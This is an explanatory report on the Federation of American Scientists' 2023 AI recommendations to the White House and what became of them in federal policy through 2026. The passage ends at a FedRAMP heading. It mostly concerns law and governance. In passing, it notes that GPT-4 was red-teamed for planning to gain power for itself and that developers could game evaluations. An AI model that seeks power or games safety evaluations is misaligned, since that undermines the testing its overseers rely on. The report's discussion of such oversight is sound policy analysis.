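# The Federation of American Scientists' 2023 submission to the White House on national AI priorities

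## The 2023 request for comment and the six recommendations

In mid-2023 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organization in Washington, sent the White House six recommendations on artificial intelligence. FAS was answering a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which a federal agency asks for comments without committing to act on them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wanted the public's views on what to include in the National AI Strategy that the Biden administration was preparing. Some of what FAS asked for later appeared in federal policy, but it is harder to tell whether FAS influenced that.

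OSTP published its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register on May 26, 2023. Its 29 questions cover topics including national security, civil rights, elections, jobs, greenhouse gases and the government's own use of AI. OSTP allowed each organization one response of at most ten pages, due by July 7, and promised to "consider each comment". It said the list had few questions on research and development because other recent requests had covered the subject, and that it would also draw on the responses to those. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that OSTP received 491 comments on this request.

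Scientists founded FAS in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, and its staff still publish widely used estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. By 2023 it also wrote policy memos and placed fellows in government jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annual Report 2023* (2023) reports 47 memos and 71 fellows placed over the fiscal year. One fellow worked inside OSTP, on a national assessment of nature.

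OSTP refused late comments, so FAS must have filed by July 7. On July 12, FAS published a short summary, *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy*, which its staff pages list under Liam Alexander, Jack Titus and Divyansh Kaushik.

### The six recommendations

OSTP had asked respondents to note which questions they were answering. FAS's summary has no question numbers, so the ones below are a match by subject. In the summary, FAS recommended the following:

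1. OSTP should work with "a suitable agency" on a protocol for assessing the risks of any frontier model before release. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time.) The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the benchmarks and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the protocol. This fits questions 1 and 3, on safety measures and on voluntary or mandatory oversight.
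2. Every federal agency that pays for an AI project should make a risk management framework compulsory for it, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) should ask grant applicants to document their compliance. Questions 2 and 26 cover this, the latter being about protections in AI systems that the government buys.
3. NSF should give a larger share of its AI grants to "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is reliable, safe, transparent, protective of privacy and free of harmful bias. Only question 1, which mentions "investments" in passing, comes near this.
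4. The government should extend FedRAMP, the program that standardizes security approval of cloud services for federal agencies, to the AI services those agencies use. The General Services Administration runs FedRAMP. Questions 24, 26 and 27 all touch on the matter.
5. The Department of Homeland Security should set up a database of AI incidents and encourage companies to report to it voluntarily. This fits question 7, on national security risks, and more loosely question 1.
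6. OSTP should work with agencies to simplify a waiver for AI researchers on J-1 exchange visas, some of whom must otherwise spend two years in their home country before they can seek permanent residence. Question 22, on the AI workforce, is the closest match, although OSTP framed it around careers for Americans.

FAS mostly wanted agencies to use powers it thought they already had. It cited Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices, for the FTC, and the department's 2002 founding statute for Homeland Security. The visa waiver already existed and only needed a clearer application process. More money for NIST would require Congress to act, but very little else on the list would, at least on FAS's reading of the law, which was generous in places.

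That probably explains some of the gaps. OSTP had asked in question 3 whether licensing or registration in other industries might be a model for AI, but FAS's summary doesn't mention licensing developers or legal liability for the harm their models do. It also doesn't set a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a rule would apply, so it leaves open which models count as "frontier". By contrast, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, responded to the same request by recommending that the government track the data centers capable of producing frontier models and require identity checks on customers who use large amounts of computing power (CNAS 2023). FAS's summary takes four minutes to read, while the full comment could run to ten pages. FAS referred readers to the comment for details, and it may cover some of the missing points.

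### The framework behind three of the recommendations

The first three recommendations rely on the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023. FAS wanted NIST to base its benchmarks for frontier models on the framework, and it wanted agencies without their own risk guidelines to use the framework. FAS also suggested that NSF ask or require researchers to apply it in their studies.

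The framework is voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. NIST divided the work of handling AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about disability benefits. Governing means deciding who is accountable for the chatbot, who has the authority to shut it down and what the agency's policies on risk are. Mapping means working out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, such as telling an eligible person not to apply. Measuring means testing how often that happens and whether it happens more to some groups than to others. Managing means acting on the results by fixing the fault, accepting it or dropping the project, and continuing to monitor the chatbot after launch. Governing is part of every stage, and the agency repeats the other three functions for as long as it uses the chatbot.

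NIST's framework lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so two agencies could follow it faithfully, find the same error rate and reach opposite decisions about whether to launch. If the framework became compulsory, an agency could check fairly easily whether a contractor had documented its risks, but it would need a separate standard to judge whether the product was safe enough. This is presumably why FAS also asked for funding for benchmarks.

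FAS knew the framework well. Its list of submissions to agencies, *Bridging Ideas and Impact through Public Comments*, includes a November 2022 comment to NIST on the second draft. In May 2023, FAS published *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, which compared OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 with the framework. FAS objected that the leading AI companies were mostly free to decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, and it turned this objection into recommendation 1 two months later.

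### What became of the strategy

The National AI Strategy seems never to have appeared. MeriTalk was still calling it "upcoming" in July 2023, and no published document under that name has surfaced since. OSTP also does not appear to have explained how it used the 491 comments or announced that it had abandoned the strategy.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30, less than four months after the deadline. The order can partly be read as the strategy under another name. In it, Biden described a "coordinated, Federal Government-wide approach" and set out eight principles, on safety, innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and leadership abroad, which cover much the same ground as OSTP's questions. But the opening sections, on purpose, principles and definitions, don't mention the 2023 request, though they do credit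 the NIST AI RMF as an earlier step to build on.

An executive order is a legally binding instruction from the president to the executive branch. It cannot create new spending, and it can place duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. Order 14110's definition of "agency" also leaves out the independent regulatory agencies, which by statute include the FTC. Biden's instructions to agencies therefore did not apply to the FTC, which FAS had chosen as enforcer in its first recommendation.

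Biden gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, along with guidelines for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) listed new risk guidance from NIST and the start of government testing of major models before release.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Trump Administration Seeks Input from Public on National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, keeps the text of *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and marks it defunct. The revocation ended the order's instructions to agencies but did not by itself withdraw the guidance they had already published, which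 the new administration also began to review.

Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, and on February 6, 2025, OSTP asked the public for ideas again. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted the responses that April as *Comments Received in Response to* (2025). The White House released the plan on schedule on July 23, but only as an advisory document, according to *AI in every home*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. OSTP had now requested advice on national AI policy twice in under two years, and only the second request led to the document it was meant to inform.

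### What FAS said about its own part

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) welcomed Biden's order on the day he signed it. In *'Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI' is Necessary and Urgent* (2023), FAS's chief executive, Dan Correa, called the order "a significant step in the right direction". Correa recalled the organization's founding by scientists who understood atomic energy, and added that "we don't think AI represents that kind of existential threat". Recommendation 1 is closer to a product safety argument than to the concern for humanity's survival that often motivates calls to test frontier models before release. This fits FAS's choice of a consumer protection agency as the enforcer.

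Kaushik, one of the three people behind the July summary, praised the order's provisions on red-teaming and on visas for skilled workers. Neither Kaushik nor Correa mentioned the submission. An organization that thought it had influenced the order would normally say so, as FAS did about other work in its annual report for 2023. There it took credit for technical help with two Senate bills on AI and biological threats, and for a State Department pilot program that lets some skilled workers renew their visas without leaving the country. FAS wrote that it had published recommendations on visa renewal and that the department "implemented some of these recommendations". The report does not mention the six AI recommendations.

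The absence of the July comment from FAS's report tells us very little. The report mainly covers fiscal 2023. ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists*, a collection of the group's tax filings, shows that its fiscal year ends in June, a week before OSTP's deadline. The report includes a few later events, such as Energy Department guidance from September, but it omits even Order 14110, which FAS had applauded six weeks before publishing the report on December 13, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive*. The submission is also missing from FAS's own list of public comments, which includes six others from that July. Either the list is incomplete or nobody at FAS considered this comment a landmark.

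### Four tests of influence

OSTP has not said whether the submission influenced it, and FAS has not claimed that it did, so any case for influence must rest on circumstantial evidence. Four tests can help assess each recommendation's influence.

The simplest test of influence is timing, since advice can't cause a decision that officials had already made. This test can rule influence out, but passing it proves almost nothing, because a great many things happened in Washington after July 2023. Passing is even weaker evidence for actions from 2025 or 2026, which came from a different administration that had collected its own comments.

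Specific matches are better evidence that FAS influenced policy than general ones. If FAS recommends testing models before release and the government later does so, the similarity is too general to be meaningful evidence. But FAS also made some fairly specific suggestions: Section 5 as the legal basis for the tests, the NIST AI RMF as the fallback for agencies without their own guidelines, and a checklist and sample sponsor letter for visa waivers. If details like these appeared together in a federal document, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

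The best evidence that officials used FAS's comment would be an acknowledgement from them, such as a citation or an official's recollection of using it. The lack of one is weaker evidence that they didn't use it than it may seem, because an agency must respond to significant comments when it makes a binding rule, but doesn't have to when it only requests information.

The last test is whether others were asking for the same thing, and many were. Google and IBM both urged full implementation of the NIST AI RMF in their comments, MeriTalk reported, and the Bipartisan Policy Center wanted immigration reform to keep skilled graduates in the country. CNAS asked for risk assessments before release. Megan Shahi and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress sent OSTP a set of possible executive actions and also proposed legislation. OSTP had itself named the NIST framework in question 2, so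 a respondent who recommended it was partly repeating the government's own idea. For each recommendation, the question is therefore whether anything would have gone differently if the docket had held only the other 490 comments.

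## Risk assessment before release

In its first recommendation, the Federation of American Scientists called for a protocol for assessing every frontier model before release, more money for NIST to measure risks and build benchmarks (standard tests that let officials compare models), and enforcement by the FTC under Section 5. It wanted the benchmarks to work for open-source models, academic research and fine-tuned models (existing models trained further) as well as for products like OpenAI's GPT-4.

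The government now tests some frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent, and the FTC has no known part in it.

### What FAS took from GPT-4

In its May 2023 comparison, the Federation of American Scientists described what OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4 that March. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts red-team the model, checking whether it would invent false information, give biased answers, help someone make a pathogen, or plan to gain power for itself. OpenAI then corrected many of the faults they found by having people rate the model's answers and training it to give more answers like the highly rated ones.

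OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4 before release corresponded fairly well to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. OpenAI mapped risks when it chose which dangers the experts should investigate. It measured them through the experts' attacks and its own numerical tests for things like hate speech. It managed them by retraining GPT-4 and adjusting the original training data. FAS listed nothing under the framework's remaining function, governing, and did not assume that OpenAI had used the framework.

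A good match with the framework didn't show that GPT-4 was safe enough to release, though. OpenAI published an example of GPT-4 complying with a request for a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, one of the outside testers, called its own testing insufficient. FAS could not determine from the framework whether either of these should have stopped the launch. NIST advises developers to evaluate the costs of failure "regularly", but doesn't specify how often or what cost is too high. It also advises them to determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose, but even OpenAI didn't know everything people would use GPT-4 for. FAS concluded that NIST had no concrete standard for judging whether a company's practices were "adequate".

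FAS therefore asked Congress to fund NIST's work on clearer metrics and on testbeds (facilities for running standard tests) that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had already authorized. In May, FAS described the testbeds as voluntary and proposed no enforcer, but in July it proposed the FTC for that role. The FTC would have had little to enforce until NIST wrote the missing standard, which would probably have taken years, and FAS's summary doesn't cover that period.

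### Whether the FTC could require testing

Section 5 covers unfair practices and deceptive ones. Under a definition that Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

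If a company released a frontier model without testing it and made no public claims about testing, the FTC would have a weak deception case, since it would have to argue that customers reasonably assumed some testing had been done. An unfairness case is more promising because the definition includes practices "likely" to cause injury, so the FTC doesn't have to wait for anyone to get hurt. But it would have to show that this particular model was likely to injure people, and without tests there may be no evidence either way.

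The most serious dangers are the hardest to fit into the definition, because a small chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic is very bad without being "likely". The FTC argued that a low probability of very large harm could be enough in a case about lax data security at LabMD, a medical laboratory. A federal appeals court doubted this in 2016. In 2018 it threw out the FTC's order on a different ground, because the order told the company to run a "reasonable" security program without specifying what that meant. An order to test AI models "adequately" would have the same defect, at least until NIST supplied the standard that FAS had found missing.

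The FTC could instead try to write a general rule requiring testing. It would first have to show that the unfair practice was prevalent and then go through a slow hearing process. Courts have also become less willing to find large new powers in old statutes. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit authority to approve drugs before sale, and Section 5 contains nothing similar for AI.

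The best reply FAS could make is that the FTC can enforce companies' published promises. Several leading developers publish policies on the tests they run before release. If one of them skipped those tests, the FTC could treat the policy as a false claim to consumers, without having to prove that the model had injured anyone. The FTC built much of its privacy enforcement this way from the late 1990s, by holding websites to their own privacy policies. This approach also avoids the problem of the missing standard, because the FTC would hold each company to the one it wrote itself.

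The enforcer FAS chose, the FTC, was available but not suited to the job. A company can avoid liability by promising less, and the FTC would also have to show that consumers cared about what might be a long technical document. Section 5 probably can't make developers test, though it could make them honest about the testing they do, which has some value.

The FTC's record since then fits this reading. The *Washington Post* reported on July 13, 2023, a day after FAS published its summary, that the FTC was already investigating OpenAI, partly over false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid is probably the closest it has come to requiring assessment before use. It accused the pharmacy chain of using facial recognition without first checking its accuracy, and of wrongly flagging shoppers as thieves. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology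 for five years and to assess the risks of any similar system before adopting one, but this requirement applies only to Rite Aid and came after the alleged harm.

Most of the FTC's other AI cases have been about false advertising. In September 2024 it announced five, including one against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC continued to bring such cases under Trump, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. But that December it set aside one of its 2024 orders, against the writing tool Rytr, as a burden on innovation. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models in September 2026, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety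 commitments*, noted that he left out the FTC.

### What other commenters told OSTP

Other respondents to the 2023 request disagreed about whether the government should regulate models themselves or only their use. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, favored regulating models. Its response, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues), proposed requiring frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts scrutinize their models and follow shared guidelines on release. It said that developers might eventually need a license to release a model, or even to build one.

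In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wanted Congress to create a regulator specifically for frontier AI, with the power to license releases. Like FAS, they wanted to base risk assessments on the NIST AI RMF. Unlike FAS, they accepted that this kind of enforcement needed a new law. They also asked Congress to consider whether liability rules were adequate for harm caused by frontier models.

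The National Taxpayers Union Foundation was much warier. In *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Regulation*, its commenter, Nabil (2023), urged Congress not to pass a "premature" comprehensive statute and to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. A shop's customer service chatbot is less risky than a tool for medical diagnosis, even if both use similar software. The Center for Data Innovation made the same point by arguing that AI is more like the ability to do nuclear physics than like nuclear energy, and that governments control nuclear weapons without regulating physics.

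The analogy works better for AI in general than for frontier models. A capable enough model can do the work for someone who doesn't understand physics, which a physics textbook can't. The same model may also serve both a shopper and a hacker, and its developer is well placed to limit what it does for either. Fist and colleagues also objected on practical grounds that regulators for separate industries would all end up examining the same few models.

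Still, Nabil's concern about context is a problem for FAS's proposal, because nobody can assess a general-purpose model against every possible use. FAS had found this when it asked what GPT-4 was for. A workable protocol would probably have to concentrate on a few capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Schuett and colleagues proposed something close to that. FAS's summary called for a thorough analysis of potential risks but did not rank them.

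### Biden's order and the testing agreements

On July 21, 2023, two weeks after OSTP's deadline, President Biden announced that seven AI companies had promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The White House must have been negotiating these promises while comments were still coming in, so the idea can't have come from FAS. The promises were voluntary and matched the testing part of the recommendation.

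Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), went further that October by binding private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supplies for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security. The companies had to share the results of their red-team tests and describe their safety measures. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

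Biden's executive order is the closest the government has come to the protocol FAS wanted, but it only required reporting. It did not set a pass mark or give any agency the power to delay a launch. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

Biden's instructions to NIST were a closer match for FAS's ideas about measurement. He told the agency to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to help make testbeds available. This was most of the work that FAS had in mind for NIST, but the instructions bound only NIST and came without money. Congress later provided very little of the funding that FAS had in mind. In March 2024 it allowed up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute at NIST, but cut the agency's overall budget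 that year. Biden then asked for roughly $48 million more for NIST's AI work in 2025, but Congress passed a stopgap law that mostly kept spending at the previous year's level. It set aside up to $10 million for the institute's successor in 2026. For comparison, Fist and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that training a single next-generation model would cost around $100 million.

The institute nevertheless began testing. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. They resembled FAS's protocol in substance, but either company could decline to take part.

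Because the agreements did not depend on Biden's order, they could survive its revocation. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The trade publication CIO Dive quoted him complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI stayed inside NIST. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. FAS had asked for assessments of whether a model was safe, trustworthy and reliable, and most of that is now outside CAISI's focus.

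CAISI's work within that focus has grown. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported a total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see the models' underlying capabilities. This testing is more demanding than anything in FAS's summary, and it is still voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

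### The pre-release framework of 2026

Trump set up a broader scheme on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. It works roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified benchmarks of the model's cyber capabilities.
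2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The framework provides for assessment before release, as FAS proposed, but Trump ruled out FAS's idea of enforcement. He wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". FAS had wanted NIST at the center of the measurement work, but NIST has only an advisory role through the Commerce Department. The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join, officials defined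 covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks.

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, citing people briefed on White House meetings. They said the framework covers only closed models, which the public can't download, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Developers would have to limit their own employees' access during the review and log who used the model. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. FAS had wanted a protocol for "any" frontier model and had specifically mentioned open-source ones. Those arguably most need a check before release, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

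More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Officials had previewed it to selected companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). There is a decent argument for keeping some of it secret, because developers could game an evaluation if they knew exactly how it worked, as Fist and colleagues warned in 2023. That justifies classified benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why a company shouldn't know whether the framework applies to it.

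CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the text by September 10. No official version appears to have come out by December. There is also no public list of the models that have gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell how much testing the framework has produced beyond what CAISI was already doing.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised independent audits and internal controls to monitor what their models can do. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and Duball reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. FAS's choice of the FTC might finally be useful here, because the companies made their promises in public and the FTC could at least argue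 that breaking them would deceive consumers. The FTC hasn't indicated that it plans to.

### Bills that would make review compulsory

The administration has sometimes compelled AI developers to act. For example, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a general requirement to test models before release would need an act of Congress. One bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.

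Three stronger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, as the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
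- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of these would give the government the binding power over releases that FAS sought in Section 5. Each would give that power to a new regulator, as the CNAS authors had recommended, and the FTC would not be the main enforcer. None is law, and Trump still opposed federal legislation on frontier AI when the companies signed their commitment in September.

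## Risk rules for AI that the government funds or buys

A government that pays for an AI system can set conditions without a new law, because a company that dislikes them doesn't have to bid. The Federation of American Scientists recommended two such conditions. Recommendation 2 would require every federally funded AI project to follow a risk management framework, and recommendation 4 would extend FedRAMP to AI services. The government has since set binding rules for its own agencies and, more recently, for companies that sell it language models. It has required very little of grantees, and it has mostly used FedRAMP to approve AI products faster.

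### A contractor and a grantee

The Federation of American Scientists wanted agencies to make contractors "document and verify" how they manage risk. Agencies would apply their own AI guidelines if they had them, and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework if they didn't.

Suppose the Small Business Administration has no guidelines and hires a company to build software that flags suspicious loan applications. The company would name the person responsible for the software, describe what could go wrong (mainly that honest applicants wait months for a loan) and test it on old applications. If the software wrongly flagged 4% of honest applicants and one application in 100 were fraudulent, then out of 10,000 applications it would flag 396 honest ones and at most 100 fraudulent ones, so about four in five flagged applicants would be innocent. The company might respond by having an employee check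 every flag before anyone delays a loan. It would document all this, and someone would verify it by repeating the tests. FAS's summary seems to assign the verification to the contractor, which is an odd choice because the contractor has a financial interest in the result.

A grantee of the National Science Foundation (NSF) would document compliance with the NIST framework in the grant application. A biologist who wants to train a model to recognize birds in forest recordings might write that the microphones could pick up hikers' conversations, that the lab will delete any speech before training, and that it will publish the error rate for each species. Two pages would probably be enough. A mathematician studying why neural networks learn at all could not answer most of the framework's questions, because the work has no product or users.

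### Whether a voluntary framework can become a rule

NIST's framework divides its four functions into 72 specific outcomes but sets no pass mark, as FAS had found with GPT-4. That is sensible for voluntary guidance but awkward in a rule. A House task force on AI wrote in 2024 that the framework "is not a standards document", according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

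An agency buying AI can solve this problem fairly well by writing its own pass mark into the contract, for example that the software may flag no more than 1% of honest applicants. There is also a precedent for compulsory procedures without a pass mark. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, though they may still approve a harmful one. The studies change some projects, partly because outsiders can read them and sue over a sloppy one. FAS's summary doesn't ask agencies to publish contractors' risk documents, and without publication much of this benefit would be lost.

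Risk rules are harder to apply to grants than to purchases because NSF doesn't receive a product that it could reject. Its reviewers would be judging only what applicants promise to do. A small lab has no compliance staff, and applicants would be tempted to copy one another's paragraphs.

FAS thought public money justified stricter rules because the government is responsible for the AI it pays for and, as a large funder, can spread a culture of safety among developers. The first reason is convincing when the AI affects people who can't go elsewhere, such as benefit claimants or prisoners, but it hardly applies to a project that uses AI on bird recordings. The second depends on how badly developers want federal business. A company that depends on government contracts will comply, but a frontier developer may earn most of its money elsewhere. FAS would have had a stronger case for a rule that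 grew stricter with the stakes than for one covering "any AI-related project".

### The bill in Congress

The closest match to recommendation 2 is the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced in November 2023. Representative Ted Lieu and three colleagues introduced a House version in January 2024. The bill would have had the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and operate, require agencies to implement the NIST framework (ExecutiveGov, 2024). It also covered vendors, according to MeriTalk. Industry groups and academics supported the bill, arguing much as FAS did that the government should set a good example, according to Axios' *Senate NIST AI bill gets House companion* (2024).

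The House version never left committee (LegiScan, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024*, 2024), and both versions lapsed when that Congress ended. Lieu introduced a new bill on May 14, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, 2026). The House sent it to the science committee, and there is no sign that it has moved since. The new bill covers agencies' own use of AI and exempts national security systems, so it probably wouldn't affect the biologist.

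### What agencies must do

The White House moved faster than Congress. In Executive Order 14110, Biden told OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing on the NIST framework and OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. OMB did so in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, which listed 28 purposes for which officials should presume that AI affects rights or safety, according to the Center for American Progress' *The White House*. For those uses, agencies had to assess the AI's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation and keep monitoring the results.

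OMB avoided some of the problems of making the whole framework compulsory by requiring only a short list of steps that an official can check, and only for high-stakes uses. The agency was responsible for these steps even if a contractor had built the system.

A second Biden memorandum, M-24-18, covered AI purchasing and applied to new solicitations from late March 2025. Less than two weeks later, on April 3, the Trump administration replaced both memoranda with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing (Department of Energy, 2026).

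The replacement for M-24-10 kept much of it. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) noted that OMB had merged the two categories of risky AI into one, "high-impact" AI, but kept most of the listed uses. Agencies must still test such systems before deployment, assess their effects on civil rights and monitor them afterward. While OMB was revising the memorandum, the Federation of American Scientists urged it to keep detailed guidance on AI inventories, the public lists of what agencies use AI for.

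FAS's 2023 comment probably had little to do with any of this. Congress had ordered OMB in December 2022 to align AI contracts with its guidance, and the White House announced in May 2023, before the comments were due, that OMB would draft rules on agencies' use of AI. Others were asking for the same thing. In their comment to OSTP, Shahi and Conner (2023) of the Center for American Progress called for an executive order requiring risk assessments under the NIST framework for all AI tools that agencies or contractors deploy, with public summaries. They noted that the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal panel, had already recommended this in its first-year report. Unlike FAS's summary, their comment also cites a legal basis for binding contractors, a 1949 procurement statute.

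### What contractors must do

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memorandum from OMB's director, tells agencies to include two principles in new contracts for language models, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, the system or its data. Such summaries often include known risks and test scores. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

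This resembles the documentation FAS wanted, but its purpose is much narrower. Vought told agencies to seek enough information to assess a vendor's "risk management actions", but only to establish compliance with the two principles. A truthful and neutral model could still leak confidential files. The mandatory terms would not cover the loan software unless it used a language model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP and negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, added a broader clause in October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards, increase its bias or worsen its performance. The government can run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend the model at any time.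 Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

After objections from industry, GSA limited the clause to AI that the government is buying, so it generally doesn't cover tools a contractor uses internally. Shahi and Conner's proposal would have covered those tools too. The government eventually used its buying power much as FAS had suggested, but it set its own conditions. Neither Vought's memorandum nor the clause, as Will describes it, requires contractors to follow the NIST framework.

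### What grantees must do

Grantees have few comparable duties. Advocacy groups had asked OMB to include grants in M-24-10's risk practices, but the memo expressly exempted them. M-25-21 doesn't apply to grants either. The omission looks deliberate, since the Biden administration did attach risk controls to grants in its biosecurity policy.

Bateyko and Levy checked whether individual agencies had filled the gap. They searched 40,514 notices of non-defense grants from 2009 to 2024 for AI terms, read the matches, and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Only nine had conditions or judging criteria specific to AI, and some of those had little to do with safety. The Library of Congress, for instance, barred grantees from using generative AI to produce teaching materials. The Department of Health and Human Services came closer to FAS's idea when it asked applicants to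 show they were familiar with principles for safe and responsible AI.

Another 25 notices involved areas such as policing, education and health care, where a comparable AI system might have needed extra checks if an agency had used it itself. Housing officials have already used federal crime-prevention grants to buy cameras, and some then used facial recognition to track their own tenants. The housing department couldn't object, because its grant terms hadn't forbidden this. It banned automated surveillance in later grants, but agencies can rarely add conditions to grants they have already made.

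The study's data don't include NSF's notices, so it can't show what happened at NSF. The agency doesn't appear to have adopted a general requirement to document compliance with the NIST framework. Since December 2023 it has encouraged applicants to disclose any generative AI they used to write a proposal, but this disclosure doesn't address the risks of the project itself.

OMB could still add a government-wide AI condition to federal grants. The Center for American Progress proposed in 2024 that OMB address AI risk in the Uniform Guidance, OMB's common rules for federal grants. In May 2026, OMB proposed giving those rules direct regulatory force and having future updates apply to agencies automatically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*. That would make such a condition easier to impose.

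### How FedRAMP approves a service

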